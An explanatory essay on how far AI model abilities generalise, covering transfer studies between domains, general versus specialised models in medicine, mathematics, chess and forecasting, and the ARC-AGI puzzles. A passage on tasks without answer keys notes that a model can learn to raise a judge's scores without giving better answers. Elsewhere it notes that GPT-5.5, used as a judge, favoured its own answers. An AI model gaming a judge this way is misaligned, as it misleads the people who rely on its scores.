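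The two explanations predict different scores only if the developer stops working on one of the skills. Suppose it now puts all its effort into coding. The mathematics score would keep rising in the deep world but stay at 60 in the contingent world. Commercial developers have little reason to neglect a skill that their customers want, so the public scores seldom include such a case. More models and better statistics wouldn't help if every developer kept improving every skill at once.

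Burnham looked for signs of uneven effort by analysing the ECI's tests created since 2023. The first component, to which every test contributed positively, explained about half the variance. The second was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at using software tools to carry out tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. He couldn't explain this pattern until a colleague pointed out that it described Claude. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

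Burnham takes this "Claudiness" as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on programming with tools, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. If one ability governed everything, a company's priorities should have mattered less. He thinks the money developers spend on training material for particular industries is stronger evidence, though he notes that such training might also improve other skills.

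Claude's later progress in mathematics may have come from Anthropic putting more effort into the subject, or from a general improvement that finally extended to mathematics. Nobody outside the company can tell which from the scores, because Anthropic doesn't publish how much training it devotes to each subject.

Some results support the view that a single general ability underlies different skills. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.2 also beat most systems built specifically to control robots, and that it improved even on tasks it had never been explicitly trained to do. If so, something it learned elsewhere must have helped, but that could have been better programming or better vision rather than a single general ability. The RoboDojo score also rose by 37 points, far more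 than the 14-point rise in Fable's coding score.

The truth probably lies somewhere between a single general ability and completely separate skills. A single ability can't easily explain why Claude lagged in mathematics for so long, and completely separate skills can't easily explain why models improved at tasks that nobody trained them for. The remaining disagreement is about how much each kind of training helps with everything else. If most of the improvement carries over, developers can expect progress on tasks they never thought of. If little does, models may still become very broad, but each skill will add to the cost of training, and a fall in investment would slow progress on all of them. Burnham doubts that there is any limit in principle to how many kinds of task developers can include in training.

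He suggests testing models on unusual tasks they have not practised, to see whether the results follow the general component. Outsiders can't easily tell which tasks are unusual, because they don't know what the training data contain. Tests on which the best models do badly also tend to attract the most attention, so the well-known examples may be a biased sample. A more direct approach is to train a model in one domain, holding everything else fixed, and then measure its performance in the others.

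## Does training in one domain improve the others?

Transfer is a gain in one domain from training in another, as when training only on mathematics makes a model better at programming. Researchers have looked for it in pretraining, by varying the amount of computer code in the data, and in post-training, by applying reinforcement learning to one subject at a time.

### Code in pretraining

Developers have long suspected that training on code improves a language model's performance on tasks unrelated to programming. Meta raised the share of code in its training mixture from 4.5% for Llama 2 to 17% for Llama 3. But much of the early evidence came from comparing finished models such as Llama 2 and Code Llama, which doesn't isolate the effect of code because Code Llama also had more training.

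In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment with 64 models of 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They pretrained the models on text alone or on text and code, varying the amount of code and when it was introduced. On eleven tests of reasoning in ordinary language, a model that started on code and then switched mostly to text scored 8.8% higher than the text-only model, in relative terms (54.4 rather than 50, for example). The gain was 8.2% for a model that started on an even mix of code and text before switching to text, and 3.2% for one that kept the even mix throughout.

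On factual questions, the model that started on the even mix beat the text-only model by about 4%. It also beat the model that started on code alone, but the paper's figures for that margin are inconsistent, with one comparison giving 21% and two others together implying about 4%. Replacing web code with Python problems whose solutions had been formally verified improved language reasoning by 9%.

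Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, found more mixed results. They trained some 374-million-parameter models with code replacing some of the English, keeping the total at 132 billion tokens, and others with code added to 132 billion tokens of English. Comparing the two setups separates the effect of training on code from the effect of training on less English.

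Training on code helped models with arithmetic and with turning sentences into a formal notation. For example, "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes an expression with "eat" as the action, the hedgehog as the agent and the cake as the thing eaten. On the harder sentences in one version of this test, the fitted trend implied a gain of about 15 percentage points from no code to all code. Petty and colleagues found that the models hadn't only learned to close their brackets, because the share of outputs with balanced brackets barely changed.

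Training on code made the models worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, at recognising what a speaker implies, and at general-knowledge questions such as how many legs a horse has. These losses appeared even when code was added without reducing the amount of English. Across the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a higher share of code increased the gains on the tasks that benefited most and widened the spread between tasks, but the change in the average score was not statistically significant.

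In both studies, too much code in the training data hurt performance. Petty and colleagues note that Aryabumi and colleagues' models did worse on language tasks once code exceeded 25% of the data. Code also seems to help more when the output resembles code. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) suggests that small models pretrained mostly on code are better at producing tool calls, the structured messages a model sends to make another program do something. Tool calls are full of braces, colons and short quoted names, which are common in code and rare in prose. Petty and colleagues may have seen no such benefit because they fine-tuned every model on the required notation before testing it.

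Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a frontier model, which would require pretraining the model several times. Aryabumi and colleagues found the same trends at both model sizes they tested, and VentureBeat reported that they expected the results to hold for larger models. But code and language competed more strongly at the larger of the two sizes, so the best mixture may change with model size.

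### Reinforcement learning on one subject

Reinforcement learning takes much less compute than pretraining, so researchers can train a separate copy of a model on each subject. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) covers the most subjects. It introduces Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and simulation, which here means working out what a program does without running it. Its comparison uses 3,000 training problems from each subject. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,000 problems in each of four subjects, and *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares mathematics, code and puzzles.

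*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 40,000 problems each in mathematics, code and subjects that depend on knowledge. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models only on mathematics but tested them very broadly. The table gives changes in percentage points from each model's starting score.

| Study | Model | Trained on | Same subject | Other subjects |
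|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Mathematics | +27.4 | Science +15.1, code +10.9, following instructions +0.8 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | +19.6 | Puzzles +15.0, code −6.9 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Code | +10.4 | Mathematics −5.6 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Logic puzzles | +76.4 | Mathematics +12.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | +25.7 | Science +9.0, logic +9.0, puzzles +3.8 |
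| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Science | +27.3 | Mathematics +20.8, logic +3.6, puzzles +2.3 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Logic | +76.6 | Mathematics +24.2, science +13.4, puzzles +3.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Mathematics | +3.1 | Code and knowledge together −1.8 |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Mathematics | +6.5 | Code and knowledge together +1.4 |
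| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and 32B | Each of six subjects | Gains | Clear gains in mathematics, code and science, little in logic, simulation and tables |

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, mathematics improved almost regardless of what the model practised, and logic problems raised the mathematics score nearly as much as mathematics problems did. Logic depended much more on direct practice. The test used knights-and-knaves puzzles, where knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. Training on these puzzles raised the model's logic score from 21% to 98%, while training on other subjects never got it above 33%.

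Some of these gains probably come from learning to format answers rather than from better reasoning. A model that has only been pretrained often fails to put its answer where the scoring program looks for it, and any reinforcement learning can fix that. GPQA, the science test Yang and colleagues used, has four options per question, so guessing should score 25%. Their model started at about 10% and reached only 19.6% after training on mathematics. That is still below guessing, so the 9-point gain is poor evidence that the model learned any science from mathematics. Puzzle training brought it to 29.2%, only slightly above guessing.

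Huan and colleagues' results have a similar problem. They measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other reasoning tests by the average relative gain in mathematics, and report a value of 80% for their reinforcement-learning model. Most of this comes from one planning test, on which the model's score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without that test, the value is about 15%. The gains in science and code are still substantial in absolute terms, so the transfer looks real but much smaller than 80% implies.

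A drop in score can also be misleading. When Li and colleagues trained a pretrained-only model on code, its mathematics score fell, which they traced partly to rigid formatting that kept the scoring program from finding the answer. An instruction-tuned version of the model gained 3 points in mathematics from the same training.

Their finding that training on mathematics hurts coding is just as fragile. After this training, the model's score rose from 70% to 82% on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, but fell from 65% to 39% on MBPP, another such set. A real loss of programming skill should have lowered both scores. Huan and colleagues found that coding improved after mathematics training. Hu and colleagues found the same with their 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose declines came from the knowledge questions.

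"Mathematics" may be too broad to treat as a single domain. One of Li and colleagues' tests was Countdown, in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. Training on ordinary mathematics problems left the model's score close to zero, while training on Countdown itself raised it from 1% to 77%.

Hu and colleagues also compared 18 publicly available models with the versions they had started from. On average, reinforcement learning raised scores by 2.9 points on subjects in a model's training data and lowered them by 3.2 points on others. Twelve of the 18 got worse on subjects outside their training data, but eight also got worse on subjects within it, so the sample includes training runs that went badly. The average therefore reflects what people had released by early 2025 more than how well reinforcement learning can transfer.

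### Harder tests, mixtures and order

Cheng and colleagues found that training on other subjects readily improved scores on easier mathematics and programming tests, but helped much less on competition mathematics and on LiveCodeBench, a harder programming test. Scores on the most difficult tasks barely improved unless the model trained on the same subject. Compared with training on an unfiltered set, training on harder mathematics problems raised the competition score by 6 points but lowered the score on HumanEval, another programming test, by 9. If this also holds for frontier models, developers can't count on training in one field to produce expert performance in another.

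Mixing subjects avoided most of the conflict. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, one model trained on all six subjects generally matched or beat the six specialists, though it also had six times as many problems. Yang and colleagues compared mixing with teaching one subject after another:

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each subject | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% |
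| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% |
| All three mixed together | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% |

The mixture had the best average, although the best sequence did better at mathematics. Order also mattered a lot with just two subjects. Training on mathematics and then science gave 83% in mathematics and 41% in science, while the reverse order gave 78% in mathematics and 25% in science. In the reverse order, the later training in mathematics removed nearly all of the model's gain over guessing in science.

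The training method can matter as much as the subject. Huan and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of their model on the same mathematics problems, using solutions written by a larger model. This copy scored 85.0% on an ordinary mathematics test, close to the 87.8% reached with reinforcement learning. But its programming score fell from 29.7% to 21.9%, and its score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. Reinforcement learning raised the programming score to 40.6% and left the score for following instructions almost unchanged, at 70.0%.

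A likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, so it mostly changes how often the model does things it could already do. Fine-tuning on another model's solutions changes its choice of words much more widely. Huan and colleagues compared the models token by token and found that reinforcement learning had mainly made the model favor words that mark steps in an argument, such as "But" and "So", while fine-tuning had also changed its use of many words irrelevant to the task.

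### Why some subjects gain and others don't

Cheng and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both propose that reinforcement learning draws out abilities a model already gained in pretraining. Qwen's pretraining data contains a great deal of mathematics, so almost any practice in careful reasoning brings out the models' mathematical ability. The data probably contains far fewer logic-grid puzzles, so the models have to learn to solve them from scratch.

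One way to check this is to give a model many attempts at each problem. If its chance of success on a single attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 5% to 50%. Given 64 attempts, the untrained model would solve it at least once 96% of the time and the trained model practically always, so training mostly made an existing ability reliable. If the untrained model still fails after 64 attempts and the trained one doesn't, training has probably added a new ability.

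Cheng and colleagues saw both patterns. On competition mathematics, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts. On Zebra puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, the trained models stayed ahead. The trained 32-billion-parameter model kept its lead in mathematics too, so the result also depended on model size.

Hu and colleagues attribute transfer between domains to similarities in the reasoning they require. Mathematics and code both proceed in exact steps, while legal and medical questions require judgement about incomplete information. Among the 18 public models, those trained only on code gained 9.5 points in code and 15.4 in mathematics. Models trained on mathematics, code or both lost 0.3 points on knowledge questions.

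Similarity can't be the whole explanation because it is symmetrical, whereas training on logic puzzles raised the mathematics score by 24 points and training on mathematics raised the logic score by only 9. Hu and colleagues also found that training on knowledge questions improved mathematics but made the 1.5-billion-parameter model worse at knowledge questions. They suggest that the looser kind of reasoning contains the stricter kind. The pretraining account explains these cases more simply, since the mathematics score rises no matter which subject the model trains on.

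None of these researchers varied the pretraining data, so the account remains a hypothesis. Testing it would require pretraining two models on different amounts of mathematics, then giving both the same reinforcement learning in another subject. Nearly all the experiments also used Qwen models, which may be unusual. Cheng and colleagues cite work showing that Qwen's mathematics scores rise even when the rewards are random, while those of other model families rise much less.

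These experiments, which used models of up to 32 billion parameters, show no clear sign that transfer improves with size. Cheng and colleagues found much the same pattern at 7 and 32 billion. Hu and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the same families and found that larger ones gained more in the subject they were trained on, but not correspondingly more in others. Frontier models may still differ, because their developers train them on far more problems in many more subjects. If that variety produces broader transfer, as varied tasks did for Raventós and colleagues' small networks, experiments with a few thousand problems in one subject would not detect it.

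The results so far don't fully fit either of Burnham's two readings of the general factor. Training in one subject often helps another, which we wouldn't expect if the skills were separate, but models mostly needed training on logic, tables and the hardest problems to improve at them.

### Tasks that no program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs tasks that a program can check, such as sums, so it doesn't cover work like writing a business plan. People disagree about how far progress on checkable tasks will carry over to work that can't be checked this way.

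Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* treats the abilities of the company's models as rising together. Its public evidence includes CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and tests whether it can reproduce the results. Success rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. The paper also cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours. A CORE-Bench result either matches the published one or doesn't, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well models do when success is a matter of judgement.

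Toby Ord disputes the idea that performance rises together across domains, and expects it to level off lower on tasks whose results can't be checked. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months, is more pessimistic about transfer. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, he thinks language models generalise poorly and that most economically valuable skills barely appear in existing data. "Most work is highly contextual and not easily encoded into a gradable environment," he writes. A developer can record an expert doing a job well, but reinforcement learning also needs information about whether other ways of doing it would have turned out better or worse, which the recording doesn't provide.

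Ho expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion collecting data for particular fields. He is developing such data sets as products, so he stands to gain if customers believe him. One of his examples is complex analysis in bioinformatics, where he puts GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate at about 30%. *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, likewise describes improving models as piecemeal and laborious.

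Adam Hunt, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that models are becoming more specialised. According to The Decoder, he thinks models keep improving at programming and advanced mathematics because these fields offer clear rewards and plenty of data, while their writing quality and simple logic stagnate or decline. He regards the broad abilities of earlier models as a side effect of training on broad text. But he puts his confidence at about 40% and accepts that new techniques could prove him wrong.

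The experiments support Ho more than Hunt. Subjects that appeared little in the pretraining data mostly needed their own data, as Ho's argument implies. In Huan and colleagues' study, fine-tuning on mathematics solutions weakened other skills, but reinforcement learning on the same problems did not. In other experiments, mixing subjects prevented much of the interference. Developers can also test for such losses and correct them before releasing a model.

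However, almost every test in these studies has an answer key, including those that Huan and colleagues class as not requiring reasoning. The main exception is from Aryabumi and colleagues, who compared models' answers to 200 open-ended requests. Models with code in their pretraining won more often than they lost against the text-only model, by 6.6 points. This is limited evidence of transfer to tasks without a fixed answer, though it concerns pretraining, and a language model judged the answers.

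The boundary between the two kinds of task is also not fixed. For science questions with open-ended answers, Cheng and colleagues used a small model to judge whether a response meant the same as a reference answer. Reward models trained on human rankings don't need a reference answer. But a model can learn to get higher scores from a judge without giving better answers, and this risk grows the longer it trains against the same judge.

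To test all of these views, a developer could continue reinforcement learning on mathematics and code alone, saving copies of the model along the way. Specialists would then grade each copy's legal advice, essays and research plans without knowing which copy wrote them. If abilities rise together, the grades should keep pace with the mathematics scores. If Ord is right, the grades should rise at first and then level off while mathematics continues to improve. If Hunt is right, the grades should stay flat or fall, and scores should also fall when successive public models take the same tests of writing and simple logic.

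Testing Ho's claim also requires comparing a model trained on additional bioinformatics data with one that uses the same compute for more mathematics and code. If he is right, the first should improve a lot at bioinformatics and the second only a little. Outsiders can partly test the claim by repeating his bioinformatics test on each new release, but they would also need to know whether the developer had bought data for that field.

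## Do general models beat systems built for a single field?

If most fields need their own training data, as Ho argues, we might expect a system built for one field to beat a model that has to handle them all. A general model that lost to such systems in every field could still be useful, but the case that general training takes AI further would be much weaker. Some specialised systems, such as chess engines, have their own design. Others are language models trained further on text from one field, so they start with a general model's abilities.

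### Mathematics and programming contests

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives top school students six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, Google DeepMind tried the problems with two specialised systems. AlphaProof, trained by reinforcement learning like AlphaZero, searched for proofs in the formal language Lean, which checked every proof. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program that derives geometric facts by fixed rules. After people translated the problems into formal language by hand, the two systems solved four of them and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. They solved the geometry problem in seconds but needed up to three days for others, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

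A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six new problems, scoring 35 points, enough for gold. Both were general reasoning models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limits. The scores from the two years aren't directly comparable because the problems were different, but the 2025 models didn't need the hand translation or the geometry program. They did have some special preparation. Google gave its model a collection of good solutions and some hints on Olympiad problems.

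Harmonic's specialised system, Aristotle, also solved five of the 2025 problems. It wrote its proofs in Lean, so a computer can check them without an expert reader. General models have since learned to write Lean too, as Fable 5.2's work on Fermat's Last Theorem showed.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two of OpenAI's systems. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI gave its reasoning model o1 extra training in programming and added a contest strategy its engineers had designed. The resulting system, o1-ioi, wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, ran them on test inputs, grouped those with the same outputs, and used a scoring rule to choose which to submit. It scored 213 points under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, placing it near the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions allowed, it scored 362,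 just above the gold-medal threshold.

The later model o3 scored 396 on the same problems with only 50 submissions and no hand-designed strategy. During reinforcement learning, it had learned on its own to check a fast program by writing a slow, simple one and comparing their answers. But o3 was also a newer model with more training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the strategy's effect. On the contest site Codeforces, the strategy greatly raised o1-ioi's rating, from 1,807 to 2,214, but o3 reached 2,724 without it.

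### Finance and medicine

In March 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model whose training data was about half financial text. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly answered 76% of a set of questions requiring calculations from company reports, compared with 43% for BloombergGPT. BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying the names of people, companies and places in financial agreements.

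In medicine, the lead alternated between specialized and general models. Google's Med-PaLM, a version of PaLM tuned for medical questions, scored 67.2% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored about 81% in March 2023 with no medical tuning, and Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% two months later. In November, Microsoft researchers raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% by improving its prompts.

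General models did worse than specialised ones on narrow, routine tasks. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) reports that specialised models with 345 million parameters clearly beat much larger general models prompted with examples. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024), GPT-4 scored 71.3 out of 100 at finding disease names in text, while the best specialised system scored 90.0.

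For a more recent comparison, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, collected 2,756 cases from online medical communities, turned the doctors' advice into a list of criteria for each case, and had GPT-4.1 judge how well 38 models met them. Some of the results were:

| Model | Type | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | General | Not published | 39.2% |
| Baichuan M3 | Medical | 235 billion | 25.6% |
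| GPT-OSS 120B | General | 120 billion | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General | Not published | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | General | 14 billion | 15.4% |
| MedGemma 27B | Medical | 27 billion | 5.9% |

Yan and colleagues go too far in concluding that general models consistently beat medical ones, since Baichuan M3, a medical model, beat the general model Gemini 3 Pro. The general models' greater size, which they suggest explains the gap, cannot explain why Qwen3-14B beat MedGemma, a medical model about twice as large. The grading is another reason for caution, because an OpenAI model was the judge and OpenAI's models took the top two places. On a sample of 50 cases, the judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.54 with those of physicians.

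*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 medical models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, with the general models they were built from. On eight test sets, mostly exam questions, 12 of the 13 beat their starting model. But Qwen3-8B, a newer general model without medical tuning, averaged 66.0%, while the best medical model averaged 61.3%. A developer who specialises an old model can apparently lose the advantage when a better general model comes out.

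Ren and colleagues also wrote questions based on 1,000 hospital admissions, such as which drug was missing from a patient's prescriptions. Medical training had improved MedGemma-4B's exam scores, but on these questions it scored 26.9%, compared with 37.1% for the model it was built from. The best of the small medical models scored 43.3%, almost the same as Qwen3-8B, and GPT-5 scored 64.1%.

Whether a medical model beats its general counterpart can depend on the test. UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, beat the ordinary version on both the exams and the hospital questions. But Keng and Sun (2026) found in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* that it was slightly worse at choosing the right definition of a medical term (74.1% against 76.1%, which could be chance). It was clearly worse at judging whether a word was jargon in its context (53.1%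 against 58.8%), because it treated too many ordinary words as technical terms.

*MEDSYN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent result for specialist models. It tested 18 models on choosing the final diagnosis in complex cases with scans, laboratory results and other images. In cardiology and respiratory medicine, medical models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged 64.1%, compared with 60.0% for the leading closed general models and 46.2% for open general models of about 70 billion parameters.

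The medical models' lead over the closed ones may not hold up, because the percentages would fit a set of only 13 cases, where the lead amounts to about half a case per model. Across all specialties, 452 cases in total, the medical models scored 28 to 38% and the closed models 55 to 63%. Medical training did help at a fixed size, as two of the medical models beat the 7-billion-parameter general model they came from by 3 and 5 points on the English cases. The 72-billion-parameter version of that general model beat the 7-billion-parameter version by 14 points.

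A hospital can also fine-tune a general model on its own images. Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, found that when both kinds of model were used as released, medical models were about 7 points more accurate than general ones at answering questions about medical images. After light fine-tuning, the general models led by about 9 points, though this comparison is uneven because the medical models did not get the same fine-tuning. When both did, the general models still led by about 6 points on kinds of image that were rare or missing in the medical models' training.

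### A dispute over what doctors prefer

OpenEvidence answers doctors' questions from the medical literature and cites its sources. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, found that general models did better than OpenEvidence and a rival tool, UpToDate Expert AI. One reviewer of the first version wrote of "fundamental flaws", according to the *Peer Review File* from *Nature Medicine*. Reviewers worried that the general models had already trained on the benchmark answers, so the researchers added 100 questions from practising physicians, according to Spichak (2026) in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. The general models did better on those too. *Nature Medicine* published the study in June 2026, and OpenEvidence demanded a retraction.

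Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers, without knowing which system had written them, to 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. Each system's result is

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

For accuracy, this was +24.7% for OpenEvidence, −1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 usually gave the shorter answer, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate.

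OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, and only 149 of the 12,000 it invited finished. Still, the result is hard to dismiss, because physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers, though by less, and it led by 14.1% on questions from a public benchmark. Feng and colleagues point out that the 100 questions in the other study came from a hospital's ChatGPT system. Each kind of system therefore won on questions from its own kind of user, and doctors may ask the two products different things. Adam Rodman, a physician whom Spichak interviewed, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but asks a general model for a second opinion on tricky cases.

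Feng and colleagues also had language models judge the same pairs of answers. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, which is another reason to be cautious about the GPT models' lead on LiveMedBench, although GPT-4.1 graded that benchmark using fixed criteria.

### Where specialists still lead

Specialised systems have a much clearer lead in fields where the work isn't mainly text. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In 2020, its predictions for most proteins in a blind test were nearly as accurate as laboratory methods. Researchers who need a protein's structure still use AlphaFold or a similar system rather than a language model.

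In weather forecasting, DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) beat the leading European physical model on 90% of 1,380 measures of accuracy. It has only about 37 million parameters and produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

In chess, the engine Stockfish has a rating above 3,500, while the best human players are around 2,800. When general models played one another in a public tournament in August 2025, OpenAI's o3 won, and the former world champion Magnus Carlsen put its level at about 1,200. With a rating gap of d points, the weaker player's expected score per game is

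1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

With a rating gap of 2,300, the weaker player should score about two points in a million games. Ratings for engines and people aren't on quite the same scale, so this is only a rough estimate. Newer general models may also have narrowed the gap.

One cause of these differences is the form of the data. GraphCast represents the atmosphere with 227 numbers at each of about a million points on the globe, or roughly 236 million numbers in total. Even at one token per number, a million-token prompt would hold less than half a percent of them. The form of the data also matters in medicine. When Chen and colleagues replaced the images in their English cases with experts' written findings, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 60% to 75%.

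The transformer design doesn't prevent strong chess play. DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on 15 billion chess evaluations from Stockfish. Without searching ahead, the model reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. Like AlphaZero's network, it could only play the game it was trained on.

A simulator also helps a specialized system, as it did with AlphaZero. But mathematics and programming have automatic checks too, and general models have caught up in those fields because their developers use such checks in training. Developers could do the same for chess, though few customers would pay for it. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, had no exact simulator to practise on and learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

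A specialist model can be cheaper to run than a general model that is just as accurate. A model with N parameters performs roughly 2N operations per token, so a clinical model with 345 million parameters does about 1/200 of the arithmetic of a 70-billion-parameter model. For a hospital that has to find disease names in millions of notes, that saving may be reason enough to choose the specialist.

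### Does a general model with specialised tools count as general?

A general model can call the chess engine Stockfish instead of competing with it. The model sends the position in a tool call, and Stockfish's output goes into the prompt. The combined system plays as well as Stockfish.

Using a specialised tool shouldn't count entirely against the model. A biologist who uses AlphaFold is still a biologist, and much of the skill lies in choosing the tool, asking the right question and noticing when the answer makes no sense. But someone who knew only how to relay Stockfish's moves would play chess just as well, so the result is almost no evidence of the model's own ability. Someone also had to build Stockfish. If reaching further means covering new work without a new design for each task, a model that depends on other people's specialised tools can reach only the work those tools already cover,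 much as MYCIN's engine depended on new rules.

Results that a model achieves with general tools are easier to credit to the model. A search engine serves every field, and a model can decode a cipher by writing a few lines of Python, without anyone building a tool for that task. Tools made a large difference on clinical questions in one 2024 comparison. *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* reports that OpenEvidence gave relevant, evidence-based answers to 24% of questions, and a system that ran new studies on patient data did so for 58%. Language models without such tools managed 2 to 10%.

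Stronger models seem to gain less from looking things up. When Yan and colleagues let models consult medical sources on new cases, Qwen3-14B rose from 8.7% to 15.5%, but GPT-5.2 rose only from 36.8% to 37.2%. Giving a general model a tool also doesn't always make it better than a specialized system. In Feng and colleagues' study, physicians preferred OpenEvidence, which its developers had tuned for clinical questions, to three general models, even though all three could search the web.

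Specialised systems can also depend on general models. To give AlphaProof enough practice, DeepMind used a version of its general model Gemini to translate about a million mathematics problems into Lean. If a general model could also gather data for a field that has no AlphaFold, then design and train a network for it, the case for counting such tools as part of the model's own abilities would be much stronger. The field would still need a specialised design, but the general model would produce it instead of people.

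## Where does the generality of these models fail?

A model can do well at coding, mathematics and law without being good at learning, if its developer has trained it enough in all three. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a well-known critique of AI testing, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence. Developers can produce that skill by writing their own knowledge into the system, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or by supplying more training data.

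His extreme case is a lookup table that stores a vast number of video-game situations with a good move for each. In a new situation, it plays the move stored for the most similar one. With enough entries it could play any video game well, but it would have learned nothing useful for anything else. OpenAI Five, a real system, had some of the same weakness. It beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice, but only in a version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its opening to the public, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

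Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills across a range of tasks. The measure must account for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how different the new tasks were from familiar ones. If two systems reach the same level, the one that started with less knowledge and practised less is more intelligent by this definition. In 2019, he considered deep learning close to a lookup table, though he accepted that later methods might generalise better.

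### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure this kind of efficiency. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every enclosed area with yellow. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas, such as what counts as an object or what is inside a shape. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help.

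People take about 30 seconds per puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that tried combinations of handwritten operations. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best competition entry of 2024 reached 55.5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored nearly 76%, and passed the human baseline of 85% when it used far more compute, according to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*. Models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly in March 2026, so larger pretraining runs alone had not solved the puzzles.

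ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used rules with several interacting steps, and people take about 300 seconds to solve its tasks. The Decoder reported that o3 scored 4% at launch, while people averaged 60%. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%.

The foundation suspects that some of this skill comes from developers training models on similar puzzles. A company can have a model generate millions of them, check its solutions automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers and did not mention ARC. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC uses. This is good evidence that ARC puzzles were in the training data, though it doesn't show how much they raised the score.

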